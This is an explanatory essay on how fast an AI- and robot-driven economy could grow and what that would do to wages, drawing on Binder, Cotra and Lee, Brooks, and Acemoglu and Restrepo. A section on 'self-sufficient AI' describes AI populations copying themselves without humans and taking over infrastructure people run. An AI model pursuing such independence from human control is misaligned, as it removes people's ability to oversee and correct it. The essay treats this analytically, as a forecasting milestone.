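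Construction takes time, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost by waiting. A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machines that could be making more steel and machines. In the two-good economy, a two-year wait more than doubles the doubling time, to 21 months. Binder finds that the economy in his model still doubles in well under two years when he includes construction delays. That seems about right if builders can finish factories in six to nine months, the figure Denain and Rivière give for China. If they take two years or more, as they now do in the West, the result looks optimistic.

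If people consume half the output and reinvest the rest, Binder's economy doubles every 20 months, and so does consumption. The two-good economy grows at the same rate when people consume half its surplus. Binder thinks half is a cautious assumption, because countries and companies would reinvest more to keep up with their rivals.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that doubles every year needs the right mix of industries, and no existing economy has it. The United States has plenty of shops and houses but few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. If the self-expanding part of the economy starts at a twentieth of the size of the rest, it needs more than four years to match the rest, even if it doubles every year.

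Binder modelled this transition with a simplified table of 71 sectors, in which a planner divides output between consumption and new capacity. In the model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity is one of the slower sectors to grow, because it is already a large industry and expanding it requires a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, somewhat more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a surge in demand. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that Binder assumes AI is already running everything, while Denain and Rivière assume people are.

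In the first years, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise. He also thinks factories might employ more people while the boom lasts.

Binder's calculations start from the day that AI can do the cognitive work people do. He doesn't try to predict that day, and says that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. Fin Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the calculations in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that they show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because a maximum growth rate is the fastest an economy could grow if it had the right industries and spent everything on expansion. Someone could reasonably accept Binder's arithmetic and still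 expect much slower growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti, for example, find that automation speeds up growth only slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others.

### Fixed technology

Binder assumes that technology stays at its 2017 level, and argues that an economy can still grow if it can manufacture its workers, because it can make more of everything it already makes. Economists usually hold that a country at the technological frontier needs new ideas to keep growing, but he says this is true only when the workforce is fixed. The two-good economy shows that he is right, since it doubles every ten months even though its recipes never change.

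Binder's estimate is probably too low because it assumes fixed production methods, which people designed around human workers and their wages. His *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers how production might change if labour were nearly free. Firms could do without the buildings and services that exist only for human staff, bring average plants up to the standard of the best, and install cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to older methods that use more labour and less capital, which is why Binder looks at American tables going back to 1947.

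But the tables could also make growth look too easy. Even with 402 industries, each entry is an average over many products. One industry can make both a simple part and a very difficult one whose production takes three times as long to expand, and the average doesn't show this difference. Reducers, for example, account for a tiny share of the economy's spending, but every humanoid needs them, and today's output would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year.

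### Minerals and energy

Mining has a similar problem, because rapid growth would use up the best ores first and force mines to dig more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its cost would do little to slow the economy. Doubling the machines needed for materials adds five months to the doubling time in the two-good economy, where the materials industry uses 40 per cent of all machines. The same change would add very little in an industry that makes up 1 per cent of output.

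Mines could supply more iron at a higher cost, but this doesn't work for resources that run out. According to Binder, oil is the only resource that would run short, because the cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

Energy is a harder constraint because every industry uses it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The essential industry with the longest payback time sets the upper limit on how fast the economy can grow.

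| | Current energy sources | All-electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Maximum growth per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

These figures assume that factories run almost continuously and contain nothing built only for human workers, so the doubling time with current energy sources is shorter than Binder's usual estimate of a year. With solar power, electricity generation becomes by far the slowest industry. In the essay, which assumes 2017 production methods, he estimates that the doubling time without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one.

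Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

Solar power might expand much faster if engineers designed it for growth. Panels now last about 25 years, and most of their mass is there to help them survive outdoors for that long. A fleet that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last so long. Binder describes a system of thin panels, cables and storage built to last one year, with power lines 1,000 kilometres long. It would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. The shortest possible doubling time is about 16 days once he includes the factories that make the parts and the delays in building them.

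That limit applies only to the power system, and the design has not been built. It depends on a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more, because they need longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. The design would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, or five to six times the world's present power use, though seawater could supply more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

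### Who would want the output

Even if robots could physically multiply quickly, too little demand for what they make might prevent it. Today, factories exist because people want their products, either directly or as inputs to other products. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and argues from this that people would not quickly run out of things to want.

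But a tenfold increase is only three and a third doublings, which take about five and a half years at 20 months each, plus the slow start. New products, such as the custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care Binder mentions, would extend the growth. Even a hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings, though, so ordinary consumption could not support yearly doubling for very long.

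Further growth would need someone who wanted more machines for another reason. One such reason is the competition Binder describes. A government that fears its neighbour's arms factories may keep building its own however comfortable its citizens are. A company might also keep expanding for a few years to protect its market share, but it eventually needs customers, and its robots can buy things only if their owners let them.

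## Whether machines could do without human labour altogether

Binder's economy can double every year because it makes everything it uses, including its workers. No real industry comes close to that. In the summer of 1980 a NASA team tried to work out what it would take by designing a factory to land on the Moon and build copies of itself. The starting package would weigh 100 tonnes and include mining robots, a chemical plant, a workshop and a roof of solar cells. Each year it would turn lunar soil into another 100 tonnes of machinery.

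*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) explains closure by imagining the whole factory taken apart. If the factory can't make every one of those pieces, it can't fully reproduce itself. It also has to generate enough energy and direct all its own work. The paper calls this last requirement information closure. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from engineers on Earth would lack it.

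### Closure by weight, by parts and by human tasks

The simplest measure of closure is weight. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. People on Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Suppose an industry makes 80-kilogram robots and buys in only the chips and other electronics, which weigh 800 grams per robot. By weight, it is 99 per cent closed. If a robot contains 2,000 kinds of part and 200 are electronic, the industry is 90 per cent closed by that count. But it can't finish a single robot without the electronics.

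Light parts are easy to store. Making 100,000 robots a year takes only 80 tonnes of electronics, so a ten-year supply at that rate weighs 800 tonnes. But an industry that doubled its output every year would use 80 tonnes in the first year, 160 in the second and 320 in the third, and would run out before the middle of the fourth.

Making the missing parts is difficult because the machines that make them contain new parts too. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires half a new kind on average, the list grows by 500, then by 250, and so on, to a total of 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If it is one or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. The NASA team expected the list to end, because one machine can make many kinds of part, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

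The world economy is big enough to make all its own machines, so it is already 100 per cent closed by weight and by number of parts. Yet people work at every stage of it. Whether machines could do without people depends on closure by human tasks, meaning the share of tasks in the whole supply chain that machines do.

This share can look too high if only the labour inside the factory is counted. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open, where robots would make other robots under the supervision of only 100 people. Fanuc expected to have 200 staff within five years, less than a tenth of the number in an ordinary factory with the same output. That would be over 90 per cent closure inside the building, but the figure leaves out the people who made the plant's steel and chips.

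The last few per cent of closure can also take far more raw material than the rest. The NASA study includes estimates of how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for its chemical elements. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory gave more than 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms for a factory containing the 84 elements that American industry used, and 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which needed only 18 elements. The team concluded that it might often be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

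### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To pass the test, the machines must already be in place. If people still ran the power stations, an AI population capable of running them would fail unless it found a way to take over in time. The population must also do more than keep itself repaired. Cotra thinks AIs might at first multiply by making their software more efficient, but would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power sources to run them. As cheap materials ran out, they would have to invent substitutes.

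Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population still needs and how skilled they have to be. In one version, a thousand people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do while robots do most of the work.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when machines might become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. They are closer on the weaker milestone, which Lee thinks could be possible a decade or more earlier. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, and he hopes they would refuse.

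Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière's highest estimate was that production could reach 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. At that rate, making 100 million would take another ten years, or less than four if output doubled every year. Manufacturing therefore takes up less than half of Lee's 50 years, and most of the rest is the wait for a good enough robot.

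Cotra's forecast rests only partly on humanoids. She also thinks AI much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades. So someone could agree with Lee about robots and still expect machines to become self-sufficient sooner than he does.

### Hands and touch

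Lee doubts that current humanoids can handle objects nearly as well as people. Cotra suspects that their control software limits them more than their bodies do.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues Lee's side in detail in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are training humanoids on videos of people working, but the videos record none of what those receptors detect.

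Brooks has an answer to the obvious reply that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. In each case, he argues, engineers first processed the data in ways that preserved what people need to hear, see or read. For speech and images, they could draw on technology built to store and transmit sounds and pictures. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so companies don't have the right data to learn from. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. (Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather fund humanoids.)

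He illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches but still managed to light one, taking about four times as long. A robot with the same handicap would have a task effectiveness of about 0.25, which is too low for a rented Digit but might be enough for a much cheaper machine.

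Brooks also pointed readers to 15 household challenges devised by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson wasn't sure that most robot hands could make the fingertip movement needed to open a dog-waste bag. Three months later, a robot with simple grippers from the company Physical Intelligence was doing it. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the company completed 11 of the 15 challenges, including spreading peanut butter and using a key, without any force sensors. The robot infers force by using wrist cameras to see how far its rubber fingers and the objects bend. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do, and cut his minimum estimate for home robots from 15 years to six.

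Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) is good evidence that robots can learn delicate tasks from video, but weaker evidence that they are ready for work. The average success rate was 52 per cent, and at that rate a robot would complete five tasks in a row about 4 per cent of the time. The robot's grippers were physically incapable of two of the hardest challenges, peeling an orange and hanging up an inside-out shirt. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data, but Holson warns that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards general use takes about ten times more data.

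Robots do better at one job repeated all day. Physical Intelligence reports that a robot made by its partner Ultra packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person helped the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The result suggests that useful work needs less dexterity than Brooks implies, though a packing robot at a fixed workstation doesn't refute his prediction about humanoids.

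Robots may not need human-like hands. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. He also expects engineers to redesign the work, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip a handle. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

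### Durability and repair

A human body can work for decades in all kinds of conditions, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasts this with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days.

But robots that broke down often could still be self-sufficient if they could repair each other. If each robot ran for a week between failures and another robot took eight hours to fix it, repairs would use about 5 per cent of all robot labour. Lee concedes that an AI population needing only a thousand bodies could keep replacing them even if each one failed every week.

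With millions of robots, the supply of replacement parts becomes a problem. If each robot wore out an elbow motor and its precision gearbox every week, a million robots would need 52 million gearboxes a year, about 17 times the world's present output of planetary reducers. If the motor and gearbox lasted a year, they would need one million. So robots don't have to last as long as people, but weekly failures would be too frequent for a large population.

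### Rare tasks in many places

Cotra imagines millions of robots with people doing a few jobs "around the edges". Lee objects that those jobs are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. The same goes for logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

Suppose 100,000 such sites each need a person for 1 per cent of the time. Unless workers can travel between sites, the system needs at least 100,000 workers, and over 400,000 to keep somebody on call at each site around the clock. Counting only the hours worked understates this dependence on people, because the work adds up to only 1,000 full-time posts.

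How far AI could reduce this number depends on why the robots need help. Someone can remotely advise a robot that has the right tools but can't work out what to do, but if the robot can't reach the broken part, a person or another machine has to be there.

Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could do the rare tasks, but a robot on standby has to be cheap. A site that needs one 1 per cent of the time would use it for about 88 hours a year. Renting a Digit at $107,000 a year would then cost more than $1,200 per hour of use. Todd's hypothetical $10,000 robot, used at the same rate for three years, would cost about $38 an hour before maintenance, close to the cost of a warehouse worker.

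AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that such tasks hardly matter. Factories already use chains of simple machines that each repeat one motion very fast, and these can be far more productive for their cost than robots with hands. The remaining work, such as assembling a unique machine, is among the hardest to automate but also rare, so automating it would save little labour. This is a good argument about productivity, but it doesn't show that machines could do without human labour altogether. If a mine's main pump fails once in five years and only a person can mend it, the mine still depends on people.

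### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Doing without human labour also requires information about how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. This is because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. People gain this tacit knowledge by doing a job and find it hard to write down. A chip factory that depended on it would lack NASA's information closure even if robots could do every physical task.

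Cotra replies that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on these workers' jobs before anybody disappeared, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply seems strong for routine work, since automation would happen while the experts were still there to demonstrate tasks and correct mistakes. It is weaker for faults that occur once in ten years, because there may be no examples to learn from. Trial and error could fill some of those gaps, but it would be slow if each failed attempt ruined a batch of chips or broke a machine. Lee's example is a thought experiment, and he says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and count the tasks that people still do. She guesses that AI now depends on tens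 of millions of people.

### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder doesn't think a few remaining human tasks would hold growth back for long. If machines do 19 tasks out of 20, the people who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining one, so output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers. By then, he argues, somebody will probably have automated the last task too.

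The arithmetic is right if every task takes the same amount of labour and every worker can do the one that remains. More generally:

> largest possible increase in output = share of workers able to do the remaining tasks ÷ share of today's labour those tasks need

If everybody can do the remaining 5 per cent, output can grow twentyfold. If only a fifth of workers can, because the others lack the skill or won't move to where the work is, it can grow only fourfold. If the task needs a specialist and every specialist is already busy, output can't grow until more specialists finish their training.

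Workers would also have to change jobs quickly. If output doubled every year, the share of people doing the last task would have to rise from 5 per cent to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 per cent. In the fourth year alone, two workers in five would have to change jobs, and many would have to move house. Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first, which would leave more time for the early job changes.

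Cotra's cameras and earpieces could help here. If AI could already give the instructions and a new worker only had to carry them out, the worker might be useful within days. This would not help much with work that takes manual practice, and it would not solve the problem of getting workers to Chile.

Even if the twentyfold increase happened, the economy would be no closer to doing without people, because everyone would be working on the last task.

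### Whether profit would automate the last tasks

Suppose 1,000 people do one of the last human tasks for $60,000 a year each, and a machine that could replace them would cost $1 billion to develop. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the machine would cost $100 million a year to save $60 million in wages, so nobody would build it. Lee expects such cases to be common, with companies automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hiring a person for the rest and expanding the whole system.

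But the machine would be worth building if output doubled and the task then needed 2,000 people, because the wage bill would be $120 million. The same would be true if wages rose above $100,000. If a shortage of these workers were holding up factories that could earn another $1 billion a year, the machine could pay for itself in about a year, even without saving any wages.

Easy growth and rapid full automation are in tension. If many people can move into the last tasks that machines can't do, growth continues, but wages stay low and firms have less reason to automate. If few people can do those tasks, the shortage of workers slows growth but makes automation very profitable.

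The incentive to replace human workers might be strong in chip factories. Lee asks whether replacing the staff would make the factories run much faster, since he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that the bigger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and new plants elsewhere struggle to find trained workers. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI is capable enough, and she expects regulation and physical bottlenecks to delay them by no more than a couple of years.

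That race might not reach every supplier. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive may be weaker for makers of the thousands of components further up the supply chain. A company with 12 employees that makes a cheap valve has little reason to spend millions replacing those workers, and its customers would rather pay a bit more for valves than automate the company themselves.

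If every remaining task needs its own machine, some machines will never justify their development cost. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. If a robot developed for warehouses and building sites can also make valves, the valve company only has to buy a few. Lee is therefore watching humanoids. If robotics advances quickly but companies make very few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. If humanoids take over a growing share of jobs without special engineering for each one, he thinks that share could reach 100 per cent after a decade or so.

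## What robot labour does to human jobs and wages

Robots can hold down wages long before machines can do every job. A rented Digit that works 120 hours a week costs $17 an hour. If a warehouse can rent as many robots as it wants at that price, and their task effectiveness is 0.5, a human-equivalent hour of robot work costs $34. The warehouse then has no reason to pay more than $34 for an hour of human labour, including payroll taxes and benefits.

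> wage ceiling = robot's cost per hour ÷ task effectiveness

| Robot's cost per hour | Ceiling at effectiveness 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | $204 | $102 | $51 | $25.50 |
| $17 | $68 | $34 | $17 | $8.50 |
| $5 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $2.50 |
| $0.68 | $2.72 | $1.36 | $0.68 | $0.34 |

The top row is for a Digit working a single shift. The bottom row is for Binder's hypothetical $30,000 robot, which runs day and night for five years with free electricity and repairs.

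Sankar estimates that American warehouse labour costs $24 to $28 an hour, so a ceiling of $34 would have no effect. If the $17 robot's effectiveness rose from 0.5 to 0.71, the ceiling would fall to $24. If instead the robot became 20 per cent cheaper and 20 per cent more effective each year, the ceiling would fall by a third a year, from $34 to about $10 after three years.

The formula describes the long run, when robot makers can meet any demand at that cost. While robots are scarce, employers bid up the rent, and the wage ceiling rises with it. The formula also covers only work that robots can do. A plumber's pay has no such ceiling yet, though it could fall if enough former warehouse workers became plumbers. If the legal minimum wage is above the ceiling, employers can't cut pay to match the robot, so they replace the workers instead.

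### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

What happens to everyone else's wages depends on where the displaced workers go and how much cheaper goods become. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, study this with a model in which every industry combines many tasks. Robots can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. A firm uses robots if doing so saves money, and the saving depends on the wage ceiling:

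> cost saving = 1 − (wage ceiling ÷ wage)

If labour costs $40 an hour and the ceiling is $34, the firm saves 15 per cent on each task it hands to robots.

When robots take over a task, the people who did it have to compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the goods the robots help make also become cheaper, so customers can buy more of everything, which raises demand for labour in tasks that robots can't do. This is the productivity effect, and it grows with the cost saving.

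In the simplest version of their formulas, wages rise only if the cost saving is larger than the share of income that goes to other capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. The robots that do the most harm to wages are therefore those barely cheaper than the people they replace. Suppose other capital's share is a third and labour costs $40 an hour. A robot that puts the ceiling at $34 saves only 15 per cent, so wages fall. A robot that puts it at $20 saves 50 per cent, so wages rise.

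That result assumes that workers are interchangeable and that plenty of other tasks remain. A warehouse worker who can't become a nurse gains nothing when nurses' wages rise. The model also implies that workers are harmed when robots become able to do a new task, but that improving a robot at a task it already does always helps workers, because the people who used to do that task have already left it.

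New tasks for people can make up for lost ones if they appear quickly enough and people are better at them than machines are. Robotaxis have created the job of remote assistant, for example. But with one assistant on duty per 30 cars, remote assistance provides only a thirtieth of the work that drivers would have done, though any extra cleaning and maintenance the cars need would add to that.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks will protect workers for long. They argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If machines could already do each of those things, they could do the new job as soon as it existed.

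### What industrial robots did to American jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested which effect was stronger by comparing 722 local labour markets in the continental United States. They measured each area's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, adjusted for the industry's growth. If carmakers employed a tenth of a town's workers and added 20 robots per thousand workers, the town's exposure from that industry would be two robots per thousand.

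A simple comparison of these areas could be misleading. An American carmaker might buy robots because its union had won higher pay, or a recession in Detroit might reduce both jobs and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1970 and from robot purchases in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics.

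Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs, including jobs in shops and building firms that lost customers when factory workers lost income.

The national effect was smaller than the local one because cheaper goods benefited people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total loss was around a third of 1 per cent of jobs.

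The evidence for the local result is fairly strong. The areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990, the effect remains when the car industry is left out, and other kinds of machinery and computing show no similar effect. A shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and America could still bias the estimate, though Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for several, including Chinese imports. The national figure is less certain because it depends on their model of how areas trade with each other.

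Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries across countries and reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary of the study, industrial robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Both studies could be right, because a factory worker who loses her job and takes a worse-paid one in a shop no longer counts towards the factory's average wage but still counts towards the town's.

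Comparisons between countries also have to allow for ageing. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of the difference in robot use between countries to a shortage of middle-aged workers in places such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. A country short of workers might have both many robots and rising wages without the robots having caused the rise. Its robots may also fill jobs that people have retired from.

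This evidence comes from older robots, mostly arms that repeated a programmed movement. They cost roughly $44,000 to $88,000 each, and about two-thirds of the total cost of using them went to the local specialists who installed, programmed and maintained them. Software-controlled robots that needed less programming might save employers more, which would strengthen the productivity effect. They might also spread to many kinds of work within a few years, leaving people less time to find other jobs. The estimate of 3.3 jobs per robot is therefore a poor guide to the benefits or harms of these newer robots.

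### Jobs building robots

Factory employment could rise before it falls. Binder expects an early boom in robot building. Higher prices for physical goods would then make idle factories worth reopening, and those factories might need more workers.

The ceiling that robots put on wages would do workers little harm while robots are scarce. Suppose a robot works as fast as a person and costs $5 an hour to make and run, but every robot has several buyers waiting. If the human labour it replaces costs $30 an hour, buyers would pay up to $30 an hour for the robot, so the wage ceiling stays at $30. As production catches up with demand, the robot's rental price falls towards $5 and the ceiling falls with it. Rising factory wages early in a boom would therefore be weak evidence that the higher wages would last, particularly for people employed to build robots that can do factory work.

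### A race between automation and investment

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) describes a similar rise and fall for the whole economy. At first, machines do only the few jobs that suit them best and make people more productive at the others. Once machines can do most jobs, wages fall as fast as the price of the machines. This result follows from Hanson's assumption that machines can eventually replace people in most work and keep getting cheaper.

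Korinek and Suh work out when the turning point comes. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate and assume that machines can do everything up to a certain difficulty, which rises over time. If each machine can do as much work as one person, people remain scarce, and earn more than a machine does, as long as:

> machines per worker > automated tasks ÷ tasks that only people can do

People can earn more than machines only if there are enough machines to do all the automated tasks. That takes more than one machine per worker when half of all tasks are automated, more than 19 when 95 per cent are, and more than 99 when 99 per cent are. With fewer machines, some people have to work alongside them on automated tasks. Those people can't earn more than a machine, and competition between workers brings everyone else's pay down to the same level.

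Wages can rise for a long time before this happens. In one example with ten machines per worker, they rise until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated, so someone watching only wages would have almost no warning that they were about to plunge. The plunge starts at around 83 per cent automation, and by 91 per cent wages have fallen by about 85 per cent.

Investment can postpone the fall by adding machines. If there is always a supply of harder tasks for people to move into, the outcome depends on how fast machines take those tasks over. Korinek and Suh's formula and the values they use in their simulations give these long-run results:

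| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Over 18 per cent | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a pace of 9 per cent a year, because there are enough machines to make use of it. Above that pace, investment is too slow to supply enough machines. The percentages are very high because the simulations assume that machinery earns 50 per cent a year before depreciation. With a lower return, the collapse would come at a slower pace of automation.

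If the supply of harder tasks runs out, however, wages fall to what a machine earns, no matter how much people save and invest. If automating every task takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the model's starting values, wages end up about 64 per cent lower than they began, while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

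If automation leaves some tasks to people, the collapse in wages could be temporary rather than permanent. In one simulation, wages fall when AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also show that scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If a tenth of income goes to something with a fixed supply, such as land or minerals, adding machines eventually stops being worthwhile. Wages then peak after about ten years and fall to a machine's earnings after about 25, even though harder tasks never run out. The size of this effect depends on whether producers can find substitutes for the scarce resource. Binder's calculations suggest that most minerals would not hold back growth much, but land is harder to replace. But if machines also speed up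 research, better technology can raise the earnings of both workers and machines.

### If people keep a few tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, are more optimistic about workers for the next few decades, because they assume that tasks are hard to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarcest task limits total output, so even infinitely fast machines add only so much:

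> output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose machines did cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, instantly and without limit. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

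The long-run effect on workers depends on whether some tasks always need people. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to capital. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, capital's share of income falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful in the other tasks that only human work is scarce. This corresponds to the case in Korinek and Suh where investment outpaces automation. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays at about 37 per cent.

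In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the past record of American private business, growth is nearly identical in the three cases for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the cases would diverge much sooner, and growth would explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks could never be automated.

These numbers are uncertain because the paper is a preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate when each past task became automated. They find that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if past automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that lower limit drops to 0.1 points. The model also treats everyone as equally able to do the last tasks. If those tasks need particular skills, the people who have them could become very rich while everyone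 else faces the wage ceiling.

### A wage ceiling for every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. In his model, computing power includes the energy and machinery for physical work. Under these assumptions, the wage ceiling applies to every job, because nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

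Restrepo expects firms to automate all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, but thinks people may keep some jobs in hospitality, crafts and live entertainment. Pay in those jobs would not keep rising, because firms would automate them too if wages rose above the ceiling. Total output would keep growing with computing power, so labour's share of it would shrink towards zero.

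That might take a long time on the figures he cites. The human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together performed about 10^21, on a 2023 estimate. That made the computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people.

Restrepo concludes that total wages can't fall below what they were before AI. If workers set up a zone without AI and produced everything as they had before, he reasons, they would earn their old wages. They would therefore agree to work in the AI economy only if it paid at least as much.

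This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's workers start with no machines, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages also fall to exactly what people would earn without machines. Workers today earn more than that because they have trucks, tools and factories, but the owners could move that capital to places where robots use it. So the guarantee covers only what people could earn without machines. Even that requires land, and the workers in the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other scarce resources limit output.

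Some workers could also lose out even if total wages rose. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually, because machines take over a job only when there is spare capacity. If automation is limited by knowing how to automate a job, wages can drop suddenly when somebody works it out, most of all for people with no other tasks to move to.

### Comparative advantage

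Economists often argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot can sort 100 parcels or pack 50 boxes an hour, and a person can sort 10 parcels or pack 20 boxes. The robot is better at both, but it gives up two parcels for each box it packs, while the person gives up only half a parcel, so it makes sense for the person to pack.

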